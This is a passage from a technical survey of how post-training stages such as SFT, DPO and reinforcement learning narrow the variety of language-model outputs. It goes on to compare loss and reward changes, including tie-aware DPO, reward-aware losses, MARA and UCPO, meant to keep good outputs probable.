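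In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 the same 100 requests after each post-training stage. After SFT, most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. This is compatible with the larger DPO effect that Karouzos and colleagues found in Instruct, which came mainly from summaries, mathematics and predicting program output. On WildBench, a set of requests from real users, DPO reduced Instruct's variety by only 2 points.

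Fortier and colleagues then asked whether SFT creates the favourite answers or only brings them out. They trained a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the five topics of the test or their usual images. When they requested 100 metaphors on each topic, the model had a clear favourite image for four of the five. In further runs they added a single metaphor for each topic:

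- If the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the outputs.
- If it used the sixth most common image, the image appeared in 1 to 12 per cent.
- If it used an implausible image from the world of food, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it. Time was still a river in 48 per cent of outputs.

They conclude that SFT can amplify a preference from pretraining but cannot introduce one. Their follow-up weakens the second claim, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Commercial datasets contain millions of examples and may well repeat an image far more often. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites such a case, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a man called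 Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Fortier and colleagues also found that some prompts make base models converge in a similar way without further training. A base model often continues a prompt as if it were part of a web page instead of treating it as a request. Some of the variety that Olmo 3 lost may therefore have been in the kind of text it wrote, not in its answers.

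### The claim that DPO leaves 40 to 79 per cent of questions with one answer

Summarising *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), Mozo Quesada and colleagues say that on TruthfulQA, SFT preserves variety, DPO destroys it, and 40 to 79 per cent of the questions then produce a single cluster of equivalent answers. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions and counted the questions for which all ten fell into one cluster.

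The two percentages come from clustering the same answers in two ways, not from different models or training methods. Grouping answers that share enough pairs of adjacent letters gives 40 per cent, and grouping those with similar vectors gives 79. The answers appear to come from Qwen3-14B, because the results on the first 200 questions match those Liu reports for that model. Qwen's developers have not published a version whose training stops after SFT, so these figures cannot show what DPO did.

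Liu tested the stages on two other families, using 200 questions and the stricter clustering by letters:

| Family and stage | Questions with a single cluster | Average number of clusters in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: base model | 0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr: after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr: after DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3: base model | 0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3: after SFT | 0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3: after DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

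Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, causes the collapse. For Zephyr, that conclusion is based on a rise from three questions to eight. The average number of clusters, calculated over all 200 questions, fell by about the same amount during SFT and DPO. In Tülu 3, it fell during SFT and recovered afterwards.

The length of the answers matters too. Liu's main tests stopped each answer after 40 tokens. On 50 questions, the share with a single cluster fell from 32 per cent at 40 tokens to 8 per cent at 200, partly because longer texts share a smaller proportion of their letter pairs. (The abstract gives 33.5 per cent at 200 tokens for a set of 200 questions, so the size of this effect is uncertain.)

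The Olmo 3 study also used TruthfulQA. The Think model lost 66 points of semantic distance at SFT and 13 at DPO, while the Instruct model lost 8 at SFT and 48 at DPO. The Instruct results alone would support Liu's conclusion, but most of Think's loss came at SFT. The stage responsible therefore differs between training recipes, and the figures of 40 and 79 per cent are evidence about one finished model.

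### Distributions that models can describe but not sample

In most of these studies, nobody knows how varied the answers ought to be. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, avoided this problem by telling the model what distribution to follow, so every permitted output is acceptable and the correct spread is known.

GPT-4o was asked 200 times, in separate calls, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 per cent of the calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 per cent. When told to answer A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with a probability of 30 per cent, it answered A every time. It switched to B when the percentages were swapped, so the instruction affected its answer, but it did not follow the proportions.

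Raising the temperature cannot fix this. For some of these prompts, the scores of the two most likely tokens differed by 14, which makes the first more than a million times as likely as the second. Restoring a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues measured the error as the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between requested and observed probabilities and halves the sum. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 if a model always gives the first answer when asked for a 70–30 split. They averaged it over five target distributions:

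| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Average error rose after tuning in all three families, although the base models were also imperfect samplers and the tuned Llama model did better than its base on one target. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as SFT without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the increase does not seem to require preference training. Further training alone is not enough to cause it, because a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining on code had an error of 0.17.

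In OLMo-2, an earlier generation of the Olmo models, the error grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO contributed about equally. Using a quite different measure, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) found in *I've Seen How This Goes* that variety fell at the same three stages. They gave a base model several answers in a row and measured how much the earlier ones helped it predict the last, which is little when the answers are varied. The measure also discounts incoherent text, so random characters do not count as variety.

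The models could still describe the distributions. When Jang and colleagues asked for the probabilities in a single answer, the average error was 0.03, compared with at least 0.43 for every method that drew one output at a time. That test was easy because the prompt stated the proportions. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, and the model had to supply the distribution of people's answers itself.

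Researchers sometimes use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents by including a short description of a person in each call. In a test of 100 person-question pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls for 57 pairs. Combining the answers of 100 simulated people per question gave an average error of 0.46 against the real survey. Asking the model once for the whole distribution of answers, with no simulated people, reduced the error to 0.22. The model had therefore retained information about the less common answers after training, although it seldom gave them when asked for one answer at a time.

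## Trials of losses that protect good outputs from being pushed down

Researchers have tried to protect good outputs by restoring to the DPO loss some of the information that hard labels omit, or by adding a term that limits how training moves probability. Trials of these changes also test explanations of why good outputs are pushed down. If recording ties helps, for example, then forced choices between equally good outputs probably caused some of the harm.

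The formulas below share one notation. For a recorded pair, let

c = log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen))

l = log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

d = β × (c − l)

The number d is called the margin, and the DPO loss is −log σ(d).

### Recording ties

Many developers discard close comparisons before training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, whose developers trained only on pairs with a clearly better response. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested keeping the close comparisons and labelling them as ties, which required a model of comparisons with three possible results. Statisticians had proposed two such extensions of the Bradley–Terry model decades earlier.

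Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold α:

P(A beats B) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = (exp(2α) − 1) × σ(d − α) × σ(−d − α)

Davidson proposed in 1970 that the chance of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν exp(−d/2) × P(A beats B)

Chen and colleagues set α to log 3 and ν to 1, so that two equally good outputs tie half the time. The loss for each pair is minus the log probability of the recorded result.

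A training step on any pair moves log(π(A)/π(B)) in proportion to β times a factor that depends on the margin. For a tied pair, that factor is σ(α − d) − σ(α + d) in the Rao–Kupper version. The table compares it with the factor under ordinary DPO, which requires a labeled winner, here A.

| Margin of A over B | DPO, with A as the winner | Rao–Kupper, tie | Davidson, tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.73 | +0.37 | +0.12 |
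| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.85 | −0.32 |

DPO always pushes A up relative to B. Both tie-aware losses leave a margin of zero unchanged and pull any other margin back towards zero, but at β = 0.1 the pull is weak over a wide range. If A and B start equally likely and A becomes 58 times as likely as B, the margin is only 0.41. The Rao–Kupper model still gives a tie a 48 per cent chance, compared with 50 per cent at a margin of zero, so the loss has hardly risen.

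Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. They also trained a smaller model to summarise Reddit posts, treating the pairs with the smallest margins under an earlier DPO model as ties.

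The table gives the best score for each kind of training and how far the model with that score had moved from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. It leaves out one DPO run that scored higher on BLEURT by writing translations three times too long.

| Training | Chinese–English translation (BLEURT) | KL | Summaries preferred to human ones | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
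| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered the best score slightly. In translation, the tie-aware losses avoided this and reached the same quality as DPO with less than half the divergence. The summary results rest on 256 comparisons per model, so gaps of three points could be due to chance. The advantage disappeared on French–English translation, where BLEURT scores were nearly the same for all four. The tie-aware models scored slightly worse on COMET, another automatic measure, and many of them produced translations that were too long.

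The researchers also checked that the labels on their tied summaries were close to random. When they swapped the winner and loser of every tied pair and retrained with DPO, the win rate rose from 58.6 to 60.9 per cent. The tie-aware losses reached 68.0 and 68.8 per cent at the same β.

The researchers also computed margins on tied translation pairs that no model had trained on. These margins come closer to showing what happened to good outputs labeled as losers, which quality scores cannot show. At β = 1, the margin is the logarithm of the factor by which the ratio of the two translations' probabilities has changed.

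| Training | Standard deviation of the margin on unseen ties | Corresponding change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 7.9 | about 2,700-fold |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.7 | about 15-fold |
| Davidson | 2.4 | about 11-fold |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.7 | about 5-fold |

Discarding ties therefore does not protect tied outputs. A model trained only on clear pairs favoured one of two near-equal translations by a very large factor. Including ties in the data removed most of this preference even with ordinary DPO, because near-random labels on ties cancel out across many pairs. The tie-aware losses reduced the preference slightly more, without the drop in quality, but the models trained with them were worse at recognising clear winners. At β = 0.1, the Rao–Kupper model identified 74.5 per cent of clear pairs and 71.7 per cent of ties on unseen data, compared with 87.1 and 33.1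 per cent for DPO trained on clear pairs.

The researchers counted translations with similar scores as tied, so some tied pairs may be two poor translations. A stable ratio also doesn't show whether the two probabilities are high or low.

TODO, the method in Guo and colleagues' paper on ties, uses the Rao–Kupper formula with a lower threshold, α = 0.5, which implies that equal outputs tie about 24 per cent of the time. They trained two models on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs each, with different shares of ties, and averaged the results of six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

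| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO is ahead in every row, but its lead is largest on data without ties. On that data, it differs from DPO only in that it requires a larger margin on clear pairs, so its handling of ties cannot explain the lead. Mistral's DPO score also rises by more than four points when a tenth of the pairs are ties, which suggests that these runs vary a lot.

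Their test of preference accuracy is more informative. With human votes from Chatbot Arena, including 17 per cent ties lowered DPO's accuracy from 77.5 to 76.3 per cent and raised TODO's from 76.8 to 78.5. With UltraFeedback data, including ties lowered both methods' accuracy. Ties that people declare may carry more information than equal scores from GPT-4, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

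### Recording the size of the gap

A tie is the extreme case of a small gap in quality. When Nvidia's developers trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, they noticed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones while others were far worse. DPO widened the margin between chosen and rejected responses in both cases. The developers concluded that DPO was overfitting and "unlearning" good rejected responses. Chosen responses also lost probability, even high-quality ones.

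Their remedy, reward-aware preference optimization, takes the gap g between the two responses' scores from a reward model and treats σ(g) as the correct chance that the chosen response wins. The loss is the KL divergence between this chance and the model's own predicted chance, σ(d):

loss = σ(g) × log[σ(g)/σ(d)] + (1 − σ(g)) × log[(1 − σ(g))/(1 − σ(d))]

The loss is zero when d equals g, so a small gap has a small target. The distillation method of Fisch and colleagues, which trains the language model to reproduce the gaps of a separate reward model, has the same target but uses a squared error:

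loss = (g − d)²

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose three further losses for data in which each pair comes with a rating gap g. Rating DPO (RDPO) subtracts a multiple of the gap from the margin:

RDPO loss = −log σ(d − (β/β₁) × g)

The setting β₁ expresses how far developers trust the ratings, with smaller values for more trust. A variant called RIPO puts the same difference into a squared loss like IPO's. The third loss, ML-RDPO, adds a gap-matching term to the ordinary DPO loss:

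ML-RDPO loss = −log σ(d) + (g − d)²/(2V)

Here V is the assumed variance of the ratings. RDPO and ML-RDPO look similar but treat close pairs in opposite ways. The table shows the ratio π(A)/π(B) that minimises each loss. It assumes that A and B are equally likely under the reference model, A is the recorded winner and β is 0.1. It uses β₁ = 0.1 and V = 0.01, the values that Viano and colleagues chose.

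| Loss | Gap of 0 | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| RDPO | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Reward-aware loss or distillation | 1 | 1.65 | about 22,000 |
| ML-RDPO | 1.05 | 1.73 | about 22,600 |

For the pair with a gap of 0.05, the reward-aware loss also starts with only a fortieth of DPO's push, because the predicted chance of 50 per cent is already close to the target of 51.2 per cent. RDPO gives no protection here, because it is identical to DPO when the gap is zero and requires a larger margin as the gap grows.

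Gap matching depends on β as much as on the rewards, because the target for the log of the ratio is g/β. Nvidia's developers searched values of β between 0.001 and 1 for their reward-aware loss. At β = 0.001, a gap of only 0.05 multiplies the ratio by e⁵⁰, which permits a huge change in the probability of a whole text.

The next table shows Nemotron-4's scores after each stage. MT-Bench is a test of conversation that a language model grades out of ten, and the other scores are percentages.

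| Stage | MT-Bench | IFEval (instructions) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.99 | 61.4 | 87.9 | 66.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 7.90 | 61.7 | 88.5 | 67.1 |
| Reward-aware loss, first round | 8.21 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 70.7 |
| Second round | 8.31 | 79.9 | 91.8 | 68.3 |
| Third round | 8.22 | 79.9 | 92.3 | 73.2 |

The gain after DPO is large, especially on instructions, but the training data and starting model changed along with the loss. The reward-aware rounds used 300,000 pairs, compared with 160,000 for DPO, and filtered the chosen responses less strictly. Each round also started from the result of the previous one. The developers don't report a run that continued with DPO on the same pairs, or whether good rejected responses kept their probability.

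In a cleaner comparison, Fisch and colleagues labelled pairs of Reddit summaries with a reward model whose scores they treated as the truth, then built training sets in which the longer summary won in 20 to 80 per cent of pairs. The reward model tended to score longer summaries higher, so sets in which shorter ones usually won were misleading. On sets where the longer summary won at most half the time, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO. The best of them generally matched the language model to whichever of five reward models, each with a different length bias, fitted it most closely.

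Distillation had almost no advantage over DPO on ordinary data. On helpfulness prompts, responses from a model distilled from a single reward model won 48.2 per cent of comparisons against DPO and lost 48.2 per cent. Responses from one distilled from five reward models won 49.7 per cent and lost 46.9 per cent. The trial therefore supports distillation mainly as protection against biased samples of preference comparisons.

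In the trial by Viano and colleagues, a judge model compared responses from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RDPO, which treats tied pairs exactly as DPO does, won most often, coming first in three of the six tests. ML-RDPO came first in two and Nvidia's reward-aware loss in one. As with the Olmo 3 stories, win rates do not show what happened to other good answers.

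Ratings can also be wrong. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in up to 30 per cent of the pairs, RDPO got worse quickly with a β₁ of 1/40 but hardly at all with 1/10. ML-RDPO has the advantage that it can skip the rating term where a rating is missing, and it still did better than DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings.

Like DPO, these losses do not determine how high the two probabilities are. Viano and colleagues note a related limitation, which is that two excellent responses can have the same rating gap as two terrible ones, although a model should imitate the excellent ones and forget the terrible ones. They leave to future work a loss that uses the individual ratings.

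### Holding up the chosen output

The simplest way to control the level is to add an SFT term for the chosen output:

loss = −log σ(d) − λ × log π(chosen)

Razin and colleagues found that such a term stopped the fall in refusals, though filtering the pairs worked better. Nvidia's developers used one throughout Nemotron-4's preference training, with a very small λ, between 0.00001 and 0.001 for DPO. Because the term also teaches the model to imitate chosen responses that are poor, they first used a reward model to select pairs with good chosen responses.

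DPO-Positive acts only when the chosen output has fallen below its reference probability. As Asadi and colleagues describe it, the method puts a penalty proportional to max(0, −c) inside the logistic function. With a strength of λ, this gives

loss = −log σ( β × [c − l − λ × max(0, −c)] )

If c is negative, the bracket equals (1 + λ) × c − l. The loss can still improve while the chosen output loses probability, but only if the rejected output's log probability falls more than 1 + λ times as much. With λ = 5, if the chosen output's log probability has fallen by 10, the rejected output's must have fallen by more than 60 for the loss to have improved.

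Asadi and colleagues go further with C-3DPO, which a later version of their paper calls C2-DPO. In its logarithmic form, their constraint against both outputs moving in the same direction becomes a penalty on the sum of the two changes:

loss = −log σ(d) + λ × (c + l)²

If both outputs lose 50 in log probability, the sum of the changes is −100. With the λ of 0.0002 used in the trials, the penalty is 2, nearly three times the DPO loss at the start of training. Another form keeps the combined probability π(chosen) + π(rejected) at its reference value.

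The forms give different results in the five-output example, where the reference model gives A 0.40 and D 0.10, and B, C and E share the other 0.50. Suppose training makes A sixteen times as likely as D. Under the logarithmic constraint, A rises to 0.80 and D falls to 0.05, which leaves 0.15 for B, C and E. Under the fixed sum, A rises to 0.47, D falls to 0.03, and the other three keep their 0.50. The fixed sum protects the total probability of the uncompared outputs, but not the good ones among them, since probability could still move from B and C to E. With long texts, even the protection of the total has almost no effect, because the two compared outputs have so little probability that the others already have nearly all of it.

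Asadi and colleagues prove that, with soft labels, an exact constraint of this kind makes the chosen output more likely at the optimum and the rejected one less likely. This is a problem when the rejected output is also good. Suppose A and B are both good, the label gives A a 60 per cent chance of beating B, and β is 0.1. The ratio of A's probability to B's must then grow 58-fold. If their combined probability is fixed at 0.70, satisfying the constraint lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.009.

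A judge model preferred the logarithmic version's outputs to DPO's on unseen UltraFeedback prompts. The logarithmic version also did best on MT-Bench among several methods meant to prevent displacement, including DPO-Positive. When the researchers trained an older model, GPT-J, to write summaries, the improvement appeared at higher sampling temperatures. They caution that raising the chosen output's probability does not always give the best model, and that the best results usually come when some unseen answers become more probable. This fits the experiments with weak chosen responses.

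DPO-Shift, a 2025 variant of DPO, lets developers adjust how far the chosen output's probability rises. The DPO-Shift paper shows, by proof and by experiment, that a higher probability comes with a smaller margin over the rejected output. This is probably because outputs share parameters, so training that raises the chosen output's probability also raises the probability of similar outputs, often including the rejected one. That is a drawback when the rejected output is bad, but it protects a good answer that narrowly lost. DPO-Shift still beat DPO on MT-Bench and in direct comparisons, so the smaller margin did not make its answers worse.

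### Changing the regulariser

DPO inherits its logarithms from the KL penalty, so replacing that penalty changes the loss. One can measure the distance from the reference model with an f-divergence, which averages f(t) over the reference model's outputs, where t is π(y)/π_ref(y). Choosing f(t) = t log t gives back the KL divergence. In general, the margin becomes

d = β × [f′(t_chosen) − f′(t_rejected)]

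where f′ is the slope of f. For the KL divergence, f′(t) is log t + 1, which has no lower limit. Pushing the rejected output towards zero therefore widens the margin without end, even if the chosen output is falling too.

With the χ² divergence, f(t) is (t − 1)²/2 and f′(t) is t − 1, so the margin is β × (t_chosen − t_rejected). Reducing the rejected output's probability to zero can raise the margin only to β × t_chosen. At β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693 and cannot fall below 0.644 unless the chosen output becomes more likely than under the reference model. This limit exists because f′ stays finite as t approaches zero. Mixing some of the ordinary KL penalty back in removes the limit.

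The same condition creates a difficulty because the algebra behind DPO assumes that every output keeps some probability at the optimum, while a finite slope at zero allows some outputs to end up with none. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* looks for suitable functions beyond the convex ones that define a standard f-divergence. Viano and colleagues also considered a χ² term, which improved their theoretical guarantees but could make training numerically unstable. One possible cause is that the margin now contains the probability ratios themselves, and a long text that gains 50 in log probability has a ratio of e⁵⁰.

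Fisch and colleagues keep the DPO loss and add a KL divergence in the opposite direction:

loss = −log σ(d) + γ × KL(π_ref, π)

This divergence is the average of log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over outputs sampled from the reference model. It grows whenever an output that the reference model often produces becomes rare, whether or not that output appeared in a comparison. The table gives the divergence for three trained versions of the five-output example, where A, B and C are acceptable.

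| State of the model | A | B | C | D | E | Acceptable mass | KL(π_ref, π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gains what D loses | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| A and D collapse, E gains | 0.0049 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 2.33 |
| A takes nearly everything | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

The DPO loss is the same for the models in the top two rows, but the added term strongly favours the better one. It also penalises the model in the bottom row for moving probability away from B and C. The term does not distinguish good outputs from bad ones, so it would also penalise removing a bad output that the reference model often writes.

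How well this works depends on where the samples come from. In their analysis, Fisch and colleagues estimate the term from the compared outputs alone, which reduces it to an SFT term on both the chosen and the rejected output. This protects a good rejected output, but an output that wasn't compared gets no term of its own. In the summary trial, adding the term to DPO brought no benefit over the distillation methods. The trial measured average reward, so it could not show whether the term preserved variety.

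### Which outputs each remedy protects

The remedies address different losses of probability, and some of them work against each other.

| Remedy | Chosen output | Good output that narrowly lost | Good output that nobody compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-aware loss | No direct protection | Protected relative to the winner, if the data record the tie | No direct protection |
| Reward-aware loss, distillation, ML-RDPO | No direct protection | Protected relative to the winner, if the gap is accurate and β is not too small | Only if training adds pairs that contain it |
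| RDPO | No direct protection | Pushed down as in DPO | No direct protection |
| SFT term, DPO-Positive | Protected | Helped only if it resembles the chosen output | Helped only if it resembles the chosen output |
| C-3DPO | Protected | Pushed down | Fixed sum: total protected, good and bad alike |
| KL(π_ref, π) added to DPO | Protected if likely under the reference model | Protected if likely under the reference model | Protected if the samples include outputs like it |

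The gaps in the table suggest combining remedies. Matching the reward gap keeps the loser's probability near the winner's when their rewards are close, and an SFT term keeps the winner's probability from falling and pulling the loser's down with it. Nemotron-4's reward-aware training used both, although no trial isolated the effect of the combination. Asadi and colleagues point out that their constraint can be combined with any loss in the DPO family. In the example where B fell to 0.009, matching a reward gap of 0.05 under the same constraint would leave B at 0.22.

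Outputs that nobody compared are harder to protect, because a loss computed only on recorded pairs has no term for them. Distillation could include them, since a reward model can score any two outputs without a human label. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover all possible outputs, distillation reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but their experiments reused the labelled pairs. Even with full coverage, that optimum would keep the reference model's proportions among equally good outputs, so a good answer that was rare before training would remain rare.

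## Trials of methods that spread probability over several good outputs

Researchers have tried to spread probability over several good outputs, rather than only keep those outputs from losing it, by changing the reward, the training pairs or the KL penalty. Others have fine-tuned without any ranking or changed only the prompt. The criteria for good outputs and for distinct outputs vary between trials, so higher "diversity" can mean new ideas in one trial and only new wording in another.

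### More reward for rare good outputs

MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), a method from GX-Chen and colleagues, raises the reward of a rare good output so that it is as likely as a common one at the optimum with a KL penalty. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.006 and a reward of 1 each, MARA adds β × ln(100) to the rare one's reward, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

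MARA adds this extra reward within each batch of sampled outputs. The developer sets a threshold above which an output counts as good. The good output that is most likely under the reference model becomes the anchor z, and every good output y receives

R(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Outputs below the threshold keep their own reward. The table shows the effect on the optimum at β = 1.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
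|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.006 | 0.394 |
| Optimum with ordinary rewards | 0.799 | 0.008 | 0.193 |
| Optimum with MARA | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.108 |

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. They report that outputs became more varied with no loss of quality.

The threshold matters a lot because MARA gives every output above it the same target probability, whether the output is excellent or barely passes. If the range of rewards is known, the threshold can be a constant. For language tasks without checkable answers, the researchers used an upper percentile of the sampled rewards, so some outputs count as good even in a poor batch.

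The bonus also grows without limit as an output becomes less likely. If a text's log probability is 50 below the anchor's, the bonus at β = 0.1 is 5, five times the reward for a correct answer. If the checker accepts a correct answer at the end of a page of nonsense, the nonsense would earn a large bonus.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, estimated from its frequency in the sampled group. In the earlier group of ten, the common correct answer appeared five times and the rare one once. Their rewards become 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.1 = 10, while the four wrong answers still get 0. The group average is 2, so the common answer has an advantage of 0 and the rare one an advantage of 8.

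They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions. In one task, the model proposes causal graphs that fit some experimental data. In another, it proposes three-dimensional structures that match a view from above, and in the third, logical rules that fit genetic observations. Researchers can list all the valid solutions, so they can measure what share of them a model finds. The table gives that share for three training methods, averaged over five runs. FlowRL is an existing method that trains a model to match a distribution of rewards.

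| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The share of solutions found is good evidence of variety in content, because a reworded solution does not count as a new one. It is weaker evidence of quality, because it does not measure how many samples were invalid.

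The result for causal graphs also comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and a floor on the estimated frequency. The other 14 ranged from 17.6 to 42.2 per cent with no clear pattern. With groups of 32 and the same floor as in the best run, the share was only 25.6 per cent. The worst combination was slightly better than GRPO's 16.0 per cent.

In a second trial, a chemical language model proposed molecules, and a reward between 0 and 1 combined their predicted binding strength to a target with how easily chemists could make them. The researchers counted unique molecules above a reward threshold, which measures quality and variety together. With up to 10,000 reward evaluations, REINVENT, a standard method in the field, produced 418 molecules above 0.85, while the method with scaling produced 1,580. On a harder task with 5,000 evaluations, the counts above 0.80 were 1 and 1,478.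 The comparison did not include plain GRPO, so some of the gain may come from replacing REINVENT's training algorithm rather than from the scaling.

The method works only when outcomes repeat within a group. If a group contains 16 different essays, each has a frequency of 1/16, so all rewards grow by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. For open-ended writing, developers would first have to cluster texts by meaning. The method also preserves variety only in the features that developers choose to count. On the grid where 35 routes lead to one goal and 7 to another, the trained model reached both goals about equally often but still used only a few of the routes to each.

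### Sharing the reward among correct solutions

Uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), the method of Lochab and colleagues, adds a penalty for unequal shares among correct answers. It maximises

log Z − τ × KL(u, q)

Here Z is the total probability of correct answers, q contains their shares of that total, and u gives each an equal share. In practice, UCPO keeps GRPO's total upward push on correct answers but gives more of it to the unlikely ones. In the group of ten, GRPO gives the five copies of the common answer 83 per cent of the push and the rare answer 17 per cent. With τ at 0.5, UCPO gives the five copies 67 per cent and the rare answer 33 per cent.

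The researchers trained three models on 10,000 competition-style problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, where an answer is good if its final result is correct. The table below gives average scores as percentages. The last column shows the highest pass@64 among five other methods meant to preserve variety.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO | Pass@64, best other method |
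|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 72.4 |

Quality did not drop for the two larger models. The smallest model lost two points of pass@1 and did worse than GRPO on all five benchmarks, although Lochab and colleagues call the scores comparable. UCPO beats the next-best method by less than one point each time. The largest gains came on AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, so ten points there amount to only three problems.

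The researchers measured variety directly as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. The average rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with UCPO. An ordinary entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in general, lowered it to 0.154, making correct solutions more alike by this measure. The measure is closer to content than a count of distinct words, but it may still count the same equation in a different form as new.

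Yu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They developed a way to diagnose the loss of variety, rather than a remedy, and applied it to six existing training objectives. In all 12 trained models, the average uncertainty per token was higher in wrong solutions than in correct ones. The difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 when they compared solutions to the same problems. An entropy bonus may therefore mostly preserve uncertainty in failed attempts.

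They also used a judge model, which they checked against human labels, to discard solutions with invalid reasoning and group the rest by strategy. In the following table, retention is the effective number of strategies after training as a percentage of the number before. All models start from Qwen2.5-7B, and the scores are percentages on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training | Strategies retained | Accuracy, one answer | Pass@64 |
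|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 89.6 | 71.8 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 88.8 | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| KL-Cov | 92.3 | 68.6 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 96.2 | 73.2 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 85.9 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

The other five objectives differ from GRPO mainly in how they clip, weight or penalise updates to individual tokens. The sixth objective, Clip-Cov, is missing from the table because its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent late in training. Models that retained more strategies had a higher pass@64, but this comparison covers only five models, each from a single run. Every objective lost some strategies, though most lost about a tenth or less.

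Huo and colleagues try to undo the narrowing after it has happened. Their method, SPS, alternates reinforcement learning with a stage in which the model imitates some of its own earlier outputs. Imitating a fair sample of its current outputs would not change the model on average, so the researchers favour unlikely ones. They add correct solutions only when there are too few wrong ones. The imitation stage can therefore raise the probability of wrong solutions, which the next round of reinforcement learning has to lower again.

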